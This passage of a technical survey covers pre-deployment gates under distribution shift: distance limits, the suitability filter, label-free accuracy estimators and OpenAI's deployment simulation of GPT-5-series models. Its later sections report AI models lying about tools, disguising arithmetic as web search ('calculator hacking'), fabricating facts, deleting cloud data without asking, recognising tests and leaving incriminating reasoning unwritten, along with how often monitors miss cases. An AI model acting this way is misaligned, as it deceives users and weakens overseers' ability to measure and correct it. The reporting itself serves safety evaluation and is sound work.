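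Distance may be only loosely related to error, even when it is measured over a broad set of features. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) tested machine-learned climate models on shifted data and found correlations of 0.21 to 0.57 between distance and the increase in error, depending on the region, season or type of variable. A straight line would explain 4% to 32% of the variation. When the fit is this loose, a limit on distance will block many sound models or pass many bad ones, as with the two equally distant inboxes in the spam example.

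### Shifts that nobody simulated

A simulator can show the effects only of changes that engineers put into it. Lavoe, Yao and Mohanty (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, divide the gap between simulated and real traffic control into four parts: what the sensors observe, how the signals carry out commands, how traffic moves, and what the controller is meant to optimise. A distance between demand patterns doesn't directly measure any of these. If a camera fails to count half the vehicles in one lane, the measured pattern changes even though the traffic doesn't, so a camera fault can produce the same distance as a real change in demand but have a different effect.

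*Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (Baweja, 2026) shows how much a prediction can weaken outside simulation. Baweja studied detectors of interference with satellite navigation, including jamming and spoofing (the transmission of counterfeit signals). Baweja measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random case of interference higher than a random normal case, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In simulation, Baweja made the interference progressively subtler, and the average loss of AUC was 0.002 at the mildest shift and 0.064 at the strongest.

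Baweja then tried to predict each detector's loss without any shifted data, using a regression model fitted to statistics from the original test, such as how much the scores for interference and normal signals overlapped. R² was 0.47 for detectors left out of the fitting and 0.46 for types of interference left out. But the typical error for an unseen detector was 0.028, larger than the average loss of about 0.024. An operator who allowed for that error would have to block most deployments where only a small drop is acceptable.

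The field results were weaker. On recordings from a 2024 test campaign, where the shift was from a stationary receiver to a moving one, R² was 0.11 for unseen detectors. For unseen types of interference it was −0.25, so the predictor did worse than always guessing the average loss. It also did no better than that guess on two other collections of recordings. In one of them, detectors' AUC fell by up to 0.22 as the attacker's power increased, because a strong counterfeit signal looked healthier than the genuine one. The simulation had varied the shift in the opposite direction, towards subtler attacks.

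Extrapolating to larger shifts of a familiar kind is risky too. Taschin and colleagues tested a controller designed to adapt quickly to new traffic. Its performance stayed level up to a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.12, but at 0.209 travel time was 22% longer than with a controller trained for the new pattern. An operator who had simulated only the smaller shifts would have seen no decline and set no limit. Zheng and colleagues likewise warn that their predictions become less reliable beyond the distances in the labelled data.

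### Few scenarios and an uncertain slope

The 91 scenarios in the Utah study contain only seven patterns, all derived from one hour at one intersection, so they supply much less evidence about the slope than 91 independent scenarios would. If the invented slope of 0.8 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.2, then with a tolerated drop of 10% and no other allowance for error, the limit could be anywhere from 0.083 to 0.25. A cautious operator would use the slope of 1.2, which gives a limit of 0.083.

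High correlations don't remove this uncertainty. *TabMF* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.933 between distance and loss of accuracy on tabular data, but from only nine tasks. A rank correlation also measures only how consistently the loss of accuracy rises with distance. To set a limit, an operator needs to know how much accuracy falls per unit of distance.

That slope also depends on the model's training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) trained one controller on a single traffic pattern and another on three. They scored the difference between patterns on a scale from 0 to 1. Both controllers outperformed actuated control on most movements when a new pattern differed from the single training pattern by 0.216. When the difference was 0.603, the controller trained on one pattern caused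 longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic, while the controller trained on three still did better on most movements.

The second controller had an advantage partly because the distant pattern was only 0.349 away from one of its other training patterns. An operator with several training patterns should therefore measure the distance to the nearest one as well as to their average, and refit the line whenever it retrains the controller. If a gate blocks deployment at a new intersection, adding that intersection's traffic to the training set may be better than abandoning the learned controller.

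## The suitability filter: a go or no-go test on unlabelled user data

To set a limit on distance, engineers need to know how quickly accuracy falls as distance grows, and they can estimate that rate only from shifts they have simulated or labelled. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) estimate a classifier's accuracy on a new user's unlabelled data from the classifier's own outputs instead of measuring distance. They then test whether accuracy has fallen by more than a margin fixed in advance. The operator deploys the model only if the test rules out a fall that large.

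### From output signals to a verdict

The operator starts with labelled data that was not used to train the classifier. For each item, the operator computes twelve signals from the classifier's outputs, such as the highest probability assigned to any class, or the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. The operator then uses the labels to mark each of the classifier's answers as right or wrong, and fits a logistic regression that estimates from the signals the probability that an answer is correct.

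The operator applies this regression to the test data and to the user's data. The average probability in each sample is an estimate of the classifier's accuracy there. Call the averages A for the test data and B for the user's data, and let m be the largest acceptable drop. The test statistic is

t = (B − A + m) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B),

where s² is the variance of the probabilities in a sample and n the number of items. The denominator is the standard error of B − A. This is Welch's version of the t-test, which allows the two variances to differ. At the 5% level and with large samples, the model passes if t is above about 1.645.

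### The burden of proof

Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* gives the example of a simpler surgical procedure that investigators expect to work about as well as the standard one. An ordinary trial starts from the hypothesis that two treatments are equally effective and rejects it if the results would then be very improbable. A non-inferiority trial starts from the hypothesis that the new treatment is worse by at least the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the same hypotheses for prediction models. If d is the candidate's performance minus the reference model's, the test is

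H₀: d ≤ −m versus H₁: d > −m,

and the candidate is acceptable only if the data reject H₀.

Researchers have often used the ordinary test to answer the non-inferiority question. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports, published between 1992 and 1996, that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test had found no significant difference. An operator who deploys whenever a shift test raises no alarm makes the same mistake, because a test on a small sample can miss a large loss.

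Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.90 on test data and 0.88 on user data. If we treat each answer's correctness as a known 0 or 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, the variances are 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 and 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.1956/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points.

| Cases in each sample | Margin | Standard error | t | Verdict |
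|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 points | 1.4 points | 2.15 | Deploy |
| 100 | 5 points | 4.4 points | 0.68 | Refuse |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 1.4 points | 0.72 | Refuse |

An ordinary test for a difference would permit deployment in all three examples, because a 2-point gap is not significant with 1,000 cases (p = 0.15) or with 100. With 10,000 cases in each sample, the gap would be significant and the ordinary test would block the model, although the model would easily pass a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin. More data therefore makes an ordinary test more likely to block a model over a small loss, but makes it easier for an acceptable model to pass a non-inferiority test.

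In an ordinary shift test, the 5% is the false-alarm rate. The suitability filter instead uses it to cap the probability of missing a harmful shift, that is, of deploying a model whose accuracy has fallen by the margin or more. It does not cap the false-alarm rate. If the true accuracies are 0.90 and 0.88, the drop is within a 5-point margin, but the model still fails the test 31% of the time with 1,000 cases in each sample and 83% of the time with 100. With a 3-point margin, each sample would need about 5,300 cases before an observed gap of 2 points could pass.

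Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on subsets of WILDS, a benchmark of distribution shifts from real applications. Their main runs used a margin of zero and a 5% significance level. These settings are strict for an operator, because a user sample passes only one time in twenty when the classifier is equally accurate on it and on the test data. At an accuracy of about 0.90, with 1,000 cases in each sample and correctness again treated as 0 or 1, estimated accuracy must be about 2.2 points higher on the user's data than on the test data to pass.

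### When the 5% cap holds

The test accounts for sampling error in the averages, but not for systematic error in the regression. If the estimates are too high by b_A on the test data and by b_B on the user's data, then

estimated drop = true drop + b_A − b_B.

One good reason to estimate accuracy on the test data too, even though its labels are available, is that errors of the same size in both samples cancel. But an error that appears only on the user's data can let an unsuitable model pass. Suppose that true accuracy on the user's data is 0.84 but the regression estimates 0.88. The true drop of 6 points exceeds the 5-point margin, so the model should fail. A larger sample makes the wrong verdict more likely, with the model passing 69% of the time with 1,000 cases and almost always with 10,000.

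The guarantee therefore requires what Pouget and colleagues call δ-calibration, meaning that the average estimated correctness is within δ of the true accuracy. An operator who knew both errors could correct the margin to m + b_A − b_B, but one who knows only that neither exceeds δ has to use m − 2δ. If δ is 2 points, a 5-point margin shrinks to 1 point, and the classifier in the example would fail no matter how many cases the operator collected.

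The operator can measure b_A, but measuring b_B requires a few labels from the user. The main runs in *Suitability Filter* did not correct for either, although the regression often overestimated accuracy on user data. Such overestimates let through models that the test should block. Without evidence about b_B, the 5% is a nominal level, and the true rate of wrongful deployment may be much higher.

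### Average thresholded confidence and an impossibility proof

Methods for estimating accuracy from confidence predate the filter. The simplest averages the classifier's highest class probability across inputs, but this can overestimate accuracy because neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If a classifier is right on 90% of labelled validation images, ATC finds the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed. If 82% of the new images exceed the same level, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

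Some answers above the threshold are wrong and some below it are right. The threshold makes these two groups equal in size on the validation data. The estimate is correct on new data as long as the groups are still equal in size there.

In many experiments, the estimated accuracy was close to the true accuracy. Garg and colleagues tested natural shifts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a classifier they had calibrated on the original data. ATC with entropy as its score was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. But when the new images showed kinds of animal or object that were missing from the training data, the average error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points, depending on the dataset. With errors that large, a verdict on a 5-point margin could not be trusted.

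Garg and colleagues also proved that no estimator can work for every classifier and every shift. Suppose the operator knows the old inputs and labels perfectly and also knows the exact distribution of new inputs. Two rules for the new labels, P₁(y | x) and P₂(y | x), may both fit this knowledge but differ on some inputs. If a classifier gives the answer that is less likely under P₁ than under P₂ wherever the rules differ, its error is higher under P₁. The operator has the same information in both cases, so any estimator must give the same estimate for both, and it will be wrong in at least one. Accuracy can be identified for every classifier only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible rule for the new labels. From that rule, the operator could also construct the best possible classifier.

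The spam filter shows how much an estimated error rate can depend on the assumed type of shift. Suppose half of the old mail is spam, and 90% of spam contains a link, as does 30% of other mail. The filter marks every message with a link as spam, and its error rate is 20%. In the new mail, the share of messages with links rises from 60% to 78%. Under covariate shift, a message with a link is as likely to be spam as before, and the error rate rises to 22%. Under label shift, spam now makes up 80% of the mail, and the error rate falls to 14%. Both calculations use the same old data and the same new inputs. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with normal distributions, in which a method that is right under one type of shift must be wrong under the other.

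Collecting more unlabelled data does not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that it gives a more exact estimate of the input distribution but cannot show which of the compatible label rules produced the data. The same result applies to the suitability filter, which assumes that answers with given signals are as likely to be right on the user's data as on the labelled data.

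### Estimators since 2022

Later work has mostly improved the signals. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared twelve of them on four image datasets, scoring each by its R² with true accuracy. ATC tracked accuracy well on two of the datasets, but less well on the other two for some types of network. Confidence can mislead because a failing classifier may assign nearly everything to a few classes and be confident each time. Deng and colleagues therefore add dispersity, a measure of how widely the predictions spread over the classes. Signals that combine the two generally did best. Estimating accuracy from such a signal still requires labelled examples of shift, as in the traffic case.

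*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses a threshold like ATC's but supplements the classifier with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. It covers only covariate shift. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses another signal, disagreement between models, for monitoring after release.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, address rare classes. A classifier trained on few examples of a disease tends to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. Correcting its confidence in the same way for all classes can give the right estimate of overall accuracy but the wrong estimate of how well it detects the disease. They therefore calibrate each class separately, which also lets them estimate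 measures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that the classifier detects. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, their tool outperformed earlier methods in several areas, with a 43% lower estimation error in real-world classification. They mainly consider acquisition shifts, such as a hospital using a different scanner protocol, and assume that the patient population does not change.

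Whether an updated model is worse than the one it replaces is a narrower question, and it can sometimes be answered without labels or any assumption about the shift. When two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. If they disagree on at most 1% of current traffic, their accuracies on that traffic can differ by at most 1 percentage point. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses this fact to test updates and requires labels only for items where the models disagree, typically between 0.1% and 20% of traffic. The comparison cannot show whether either model is good enough to use.

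### The same fall in activity from users or from a failed join

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show how an estimator can go wrong when it relies on a wrong assumption. Their example is a model that predicts churn, meaning that a subscriber fails to renew, using public data from the music service KKBOX. Its inputs include how much each person has listened recently. Recorded activity may fall because people listen less, and those who stop listening are more likely to leave. It may also fall with no change in users' plans if a join fails, meaning that the database cannot match users to their listening records and enters zeros instead.

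Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and a mixture of the two, and compared two estimators of the model's F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged users who leave) with recall (the share of leavers the model flags). Reweighting gives more weight to old labelled users who resemble the current ones. Optimal transport pairs current records with similar old ones and carries the old labels over. The table gives the average absolute error over 30 draws for each estimator and for a baseline calculated by assuming the score has not changed.

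| Cause of the fall in activity | No change assumed | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join fails for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose that 10% of users used to have zero activity and 60% of them left, while only 5% of active users left, so overall churn was 10.5%. Now 55% of records show zero activity. If users have really become inactive, 60% of those with zero activity will leave and churn will rise to about 35%. Reweighting estimates this correctly because it keeps the old relation between recorded activity and churn. Optimal transport keeps the old labels, so it still estimates churn at 10.5%.

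If the join has instead failed for half the records, most of the zeros belong to active listeners. Only 15% of users with a recorded zero will leave, and overall churn stays at 10.5%. Optimal transport keeps the old labels, which is now correct. Reweighting treats all the zeros as inactive users with a 60% risk of leaving, so its estimate is worse than the baseline. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024), the source of the optimal-transport estimator, states that estimation without labels is feasible only under additional constraints.

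The suitability filter would have the same problem as reweighting. The model gives the same outputs for a false zero as for a true one, so the filter's signals are also the same. Suppose, using the invented figures, that the model predicts churn for every zero and the join fails for only 10% of records. True accuracy drops by 8.1 points, but the filter would estimate a drop of 3.2 points. With 5,000 cases in each sample, the model would usually pass the test with a 5-point margin.

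### Reproducing the fault on labelled data

Leest and colleagues propose finding out which mechanism changed and repeating the change on old data with known labels. Many data pipelines already record whether a join succeeded or how old a stored table is. If the operator sees in the log that a join failed for 30% of users this week, they remove the affected features from a random 30% of the old users and fill the gaps as the live pipeline does. They then reweight the old users to match the current ones on features the fault did not affect, such as country. Finally, they estimate current performance by running the model on this altered data and scoring its outputs against the known labels.

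They tested this on the twelve public datasets of the TableShift benchmark and on three datasets ordered in time: the churn data, taxi journeys and loan defaults. The populations differed naturally between the old and new samples, and the researchers added faults of six kinds. When the faults were missing values, the average errors in estimated F1, in percentage points, were as follows (the taxi model predicts a duration, so it has no F1 score):

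| Method | TableShift | Churn | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change assumed | 4.81 | 11.21 | 2.90 |
| Reweighting | 3.99 | 9.87 | 3.45 |
| Optimal transport | 12.22 | 15.71 | 4.22 |
| Fault and population reproduced | 2.63 | 6.84 | 3.39 |

Reproducing both changes gave the lowest error in most comparisons, though for F1 on loan defaults it did slightly worse than assuming no change. Error fell substantially on the churn data, but an average of 6.84 points is still too large for a go or no-go test with a 5-point margin.

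The method may be more useful for deciding what to repair. The operator runs the test with and without one of the faults and takes the difference as the estimated gain from fixing it. For missing values in the churn data, the error in this estimate was 1.55 points of F1, compared with 3.25 for assuming that a repair gains nothing. In a twelve-week illustration with five simulated faults, a profile join failed for many users in week 6, but repairing it would have gained little, and a changed table of payment types mattered more. By week 12, refreshing an outdated activity table would have lowered F1, because the loss in recall would have outweighed the gain in precision.

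These results depend on favourable conditions. Leest and colleagues simulated all the faults and, in the main experiments, specified for the method which ones were present. When four faults occurred together and only some were specified, the average error grew with the number left out. They did not test what happens when an operator identifies the wrong fault.

The estimate can also miss changes in the users themselves, because reweighting captures these changes only to the extent that they show up in the unaffected features. In week 8 of the illustration, performance dropped sharply as the churn rate nearly doubled, and the estimate missed the drop. The drop also appears in the data without the simulated faults, and its cause is unknown. Labels arrived after 37 days, so an operator relying on the estimate would have learned of the drop more than five weeks late.

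## OpenAI's deployment simulation: forecasting a language model's behaviour before release

Leest and colleagues changed old data to resemble current conditions and ran the existing model on them. Deployment simulation instead keeps the old data and runs a new language model on them before its release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They tested it on ChatGPT's GPT-5 series of Thinking models, which reason in writing before they answer, and OpenAI announced it in June 2026.

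### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The developer draws a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each message, it keeps the conversation up to that point, called the prefix, and discards the rest, including the old model's reply. The candidate model then writes a new reply in an environment built to resemble ChatGPT.

An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, which the developer adds to its list of known ones. The developer then sets a grading procedure for each category. In the GPT-5 experiments, the grader was another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, with written instructions for each category. The forecast is the share of replies that the grader flags. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real replies and compares the resulting rate with the forecast.

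Deployment simulation estimates the rate of a behaviour the developer cares about, such as false claims about tools per 100,000 replies. The developer can set a limit on that rate directly, without first working out how much a given distribution shift lowers performance. Measuring the distance between texts would not help much with the release decision. Comparing this month's conversations with last month's can show that users have changed, but a release mainly changes the model. Comparing the new model's replies with the old model's would detect a friendlier tone as readily as a false claim. Distribution shift can still cause errors in the forecast, because future users may write different messages from those in the sample.

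OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, already included a test called Challenging Prompts, which uses real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. This selection makes failures common enough to compare models, but it also makes failure rates much higher than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 produced harassment in 21% of the relevant test cases, compared with about 0.06% of ordinary replies.

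### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

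The researchers tracked 20 categories, 11 of them types of disallowed or harmful content and the other 9 mostly types of deception. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The results below use the April forecasts, which came too late to inform the release decision. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

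The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers tested whether the simulation correctly predicted a rise or a fall in rates that changed at least 1.5-fold between one model and the next. Across all categories and all three releases, it did so 84% of the time. In the disallowed-content categories that Challenging Prompts also covers, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

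Extremism accounts for much of that gap. No model produced extremist content on Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change for all three releases and was marked wrong each time. Excluding extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7 out of 10. The simulation's success on extremism also rests on very few cases. With samples of about 200,000, the rise it forecast for GPT-5.4 corresponds to two flagged replies instead of one.

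OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold for the forecast rates. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 across the three releases. Any sensible forecast would correlate well with the observed rates, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

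The main preregistered comparison was against that same assumption of no change. If p is the forecast rate and θ the observed one, the score for a category is

−[θ ln p + (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)],

where lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the study did not support the hypothesis that it would beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). Common categories have the most influence on this average. The simulation's gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset its loss on fabricated facts, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

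Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold. But a developer can't know in advance which categories will change, and choosing only those that did puts the forecast of no change at a disadvantage. A better argument for the simulation is that a forecast of no change never gives a developer a reason to block a release if the previous model was acceptable. Lying about tools more than tripled with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted its rate to within 5%.

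The researchers also converted Challenging Prompts results into forecast rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of only three earlier models. The simulation did better than these forecasts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

In a decision about whether to deploy a model, the direction of forecast errors matters as much as their size. Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low.

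### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later audited a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so the method could have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, an 85% drop from GPT-5.2. The observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast and more than three times GPT-5.2's rate.

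To find out where such errors came from, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it answers prefixes from its own, and r(5.4) for the rate in real use. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

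The first ratio on the right compares the same model in the same test environment on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of changes in what users write. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same traffic, so it measures how much the test environment differs from real use. The two effects can partly cancel, for example if one halves the forecast and the other triples it.

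The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment contributed at least an eightfold error to the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking may be especially sensitive to such differences because it depends on how the browser tool works.

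This is fairly good news for the method, because a developer can check the environment before release. To do this, the developer has the current model replay its own recent conversations and compares the flagged rates with those in real use. The developer can measure the effect of changed conversations only after release. That effect was small in these experiments, but the models were similar products released a few months apart. The researchers warn that their results don't show what would happen if a new model could do much more than the old one and people began to use it differently.

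Conversations also change while a single model is in use. The median variation in misbehaviour rates within a deployment was larger than the median change from one deployment to the next, although changes to OpenAI's standing instructions to the models may explain some of the variation within deployments. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

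### Models that recognise a test

A test can differ from real use even when it covers the right topics. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then behaves better, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be too low.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Conventional tests often had obvious signs of being tests, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py.

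The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, which checks for unwanted behaviour such as deception. Such statements appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from conventional alignment tests but only 0.018% of real conversations. On this and the other measures of awareness, rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

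This was an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was replaying conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. A new model has to continue from another model's replies, which may let it recognise the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of coding work in which Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%.

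Astra also received far fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol in that simulation, and the gap remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness. But this check misses any awareness that a model doesn't put into words. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so the check is weaker for Astra than for earlier models.

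### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model works as an agent that edits files, runs programs and sends network requests. One coding task can involve hundreds of such actions, and their results depend on files and services that have since changed. If the developer gave an unreleased model access to live systems, the model could cause real harm during the test, including the kinds the test was meant to forecast.

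Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. It could consult the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to network services. They tested this simulator on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A language model judge was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids. When the simulator had all of them, the figure was 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

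The test is a paired version of the classifier test described by Lopez-Paz and Oquab. A result near 50% shows that this judge found no difference, but a better one might. The researchers had also tuned the simulator against the judge over eight rounds, strengthening the judge between rounds. In later simulations with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time for Sol and 42.6% for Astra.

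A judge that can't tell simulated traffic from real traffic may still miss a difference in rare misbehaviour, so it is better to compare the rates directly. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding traffic, OpenAI found that the rates of misbehaviour were only just within the margin of error of those in real use.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's private logs, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to have their chats published in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

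Rates forecast from WildChat had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, which is better than chance but too unreliable to base a release decision on. Auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning either. In the deception categories, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

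An auditor could still use WildChat to compare models from different companies on the same conversations. But the conversations came from ChatGPT users, and nobody has shown that they predict the behaviour of other companies' models equally well.

### What zero cases in 100,000 replies can rule out

Suppose that a simulation produces n independent replies and the grader finds no case of some behaviour. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still possible at 95% confidence:

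p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from ln 20, which is about 2.996. If 100,000 replies contain no cases, the true rate could still be 3 per 100,000. At that rate, a service that sends ten million replies a day would produce 300 cases a day.

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 would contain no case 37% of the time. To rule out a rate of one in ten million, a developer would need about 30 million replies without a case.

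These calculations assume that the grader catches every case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that its monitor for coding agents caught 97.6% of clearly serious cases in a small set of real transcripts, but rated only 69% of borderline ones as serious. If a grader misses 31% of cases, the limit for 100,000 replies rises from 3 to 4.3 per 100,000. A test environment that differs from real use can raise the limit much more. If it understated a behaviour by the same factor as the simulation understated calculator hacking, zero cases in 100,000 replies would be compatible with a real rate of about 60 per 100,000.

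New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to rule out, because the audit has to detect them first. Williams and colleagues assumed it would detect any new type appearing at least ten times in the sample. For the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, allowing for up to ten new types, this gives a threshold of 2.9 per 100,000. That is about seven times the 0.43 per 100,000 that the formula gives for a known behaviour with no cases. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new type, but the only evidence that it would have detected one is its retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, which was relatively common.

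Developers could look for rarer failures by oversampling conversations likely to provoke them and then giving those conversations less weight in the estimate. This wouldn't reveal a failure that no old conversation can trigger, such as one involving a new tool. OpenAI still uses deliberate attacks and targeted tests for such risks.

### Release decisions and later forecasts

OpenAI says that deployment simulation has already informed its deployment decisions, but neither its announcement nor the research paper gives a forecast rate above which the company would refuse to release a model. Without a limit set in advance, the simulation can inform a release decision but does not serve as a deployment gate.

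Calculator hacking shows how hard it would be to set a release threshold. Suppose OpenAI refused to release any model with more than 20 cases per 100,000 replies. The forecast of 1.7 for GPT-5.4 would have passed even if OpenAI had tripled it to allow for error, but the real rate was 35.2. To allow for a 21-fold error, OpenAI would have to require a forecast below about 1 per 100,000. To establish that with 95% confidence, it would need more than 300,000 replies with no cases.

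A more practical rule would limit the increase from one model to the next, like the margin in a non-inferiority test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) already makes the necessary comparison. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, so any error that affected both simulations equally cancelled out. It also compared simulated with real rates for GPT-5.5 and found a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour such as deception.

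The simulation forecast a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI wrote that the model "meets our safety bar in this area" but did not say what the bar was. It identified real changes using an ordinary test for a difference, not a non-inferiority test. It set the significance level at 10% and did not correct for testing many categories, so two false alarms in 20 categories would not be surprising.

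For coding work inside OpenAI, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that such actions were still rare.

Few of these forecasts have been publicly checked against later use. In the April GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI called the method experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with what happened after release.

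The GPT-6 Astra card, published in September, includes a forecast for coding work inside OpenAI, but its section on disallowed content includes no forecast for ChatGPT. On 54,218 simulated tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. This is a reduction of 53%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 69% if the two counts are treated as independent. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the formula above, the rate of such actions could still be as high as 5.5 per 100,000 tasks. OpenAI treats the results as an additional signal about internal risk, not as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

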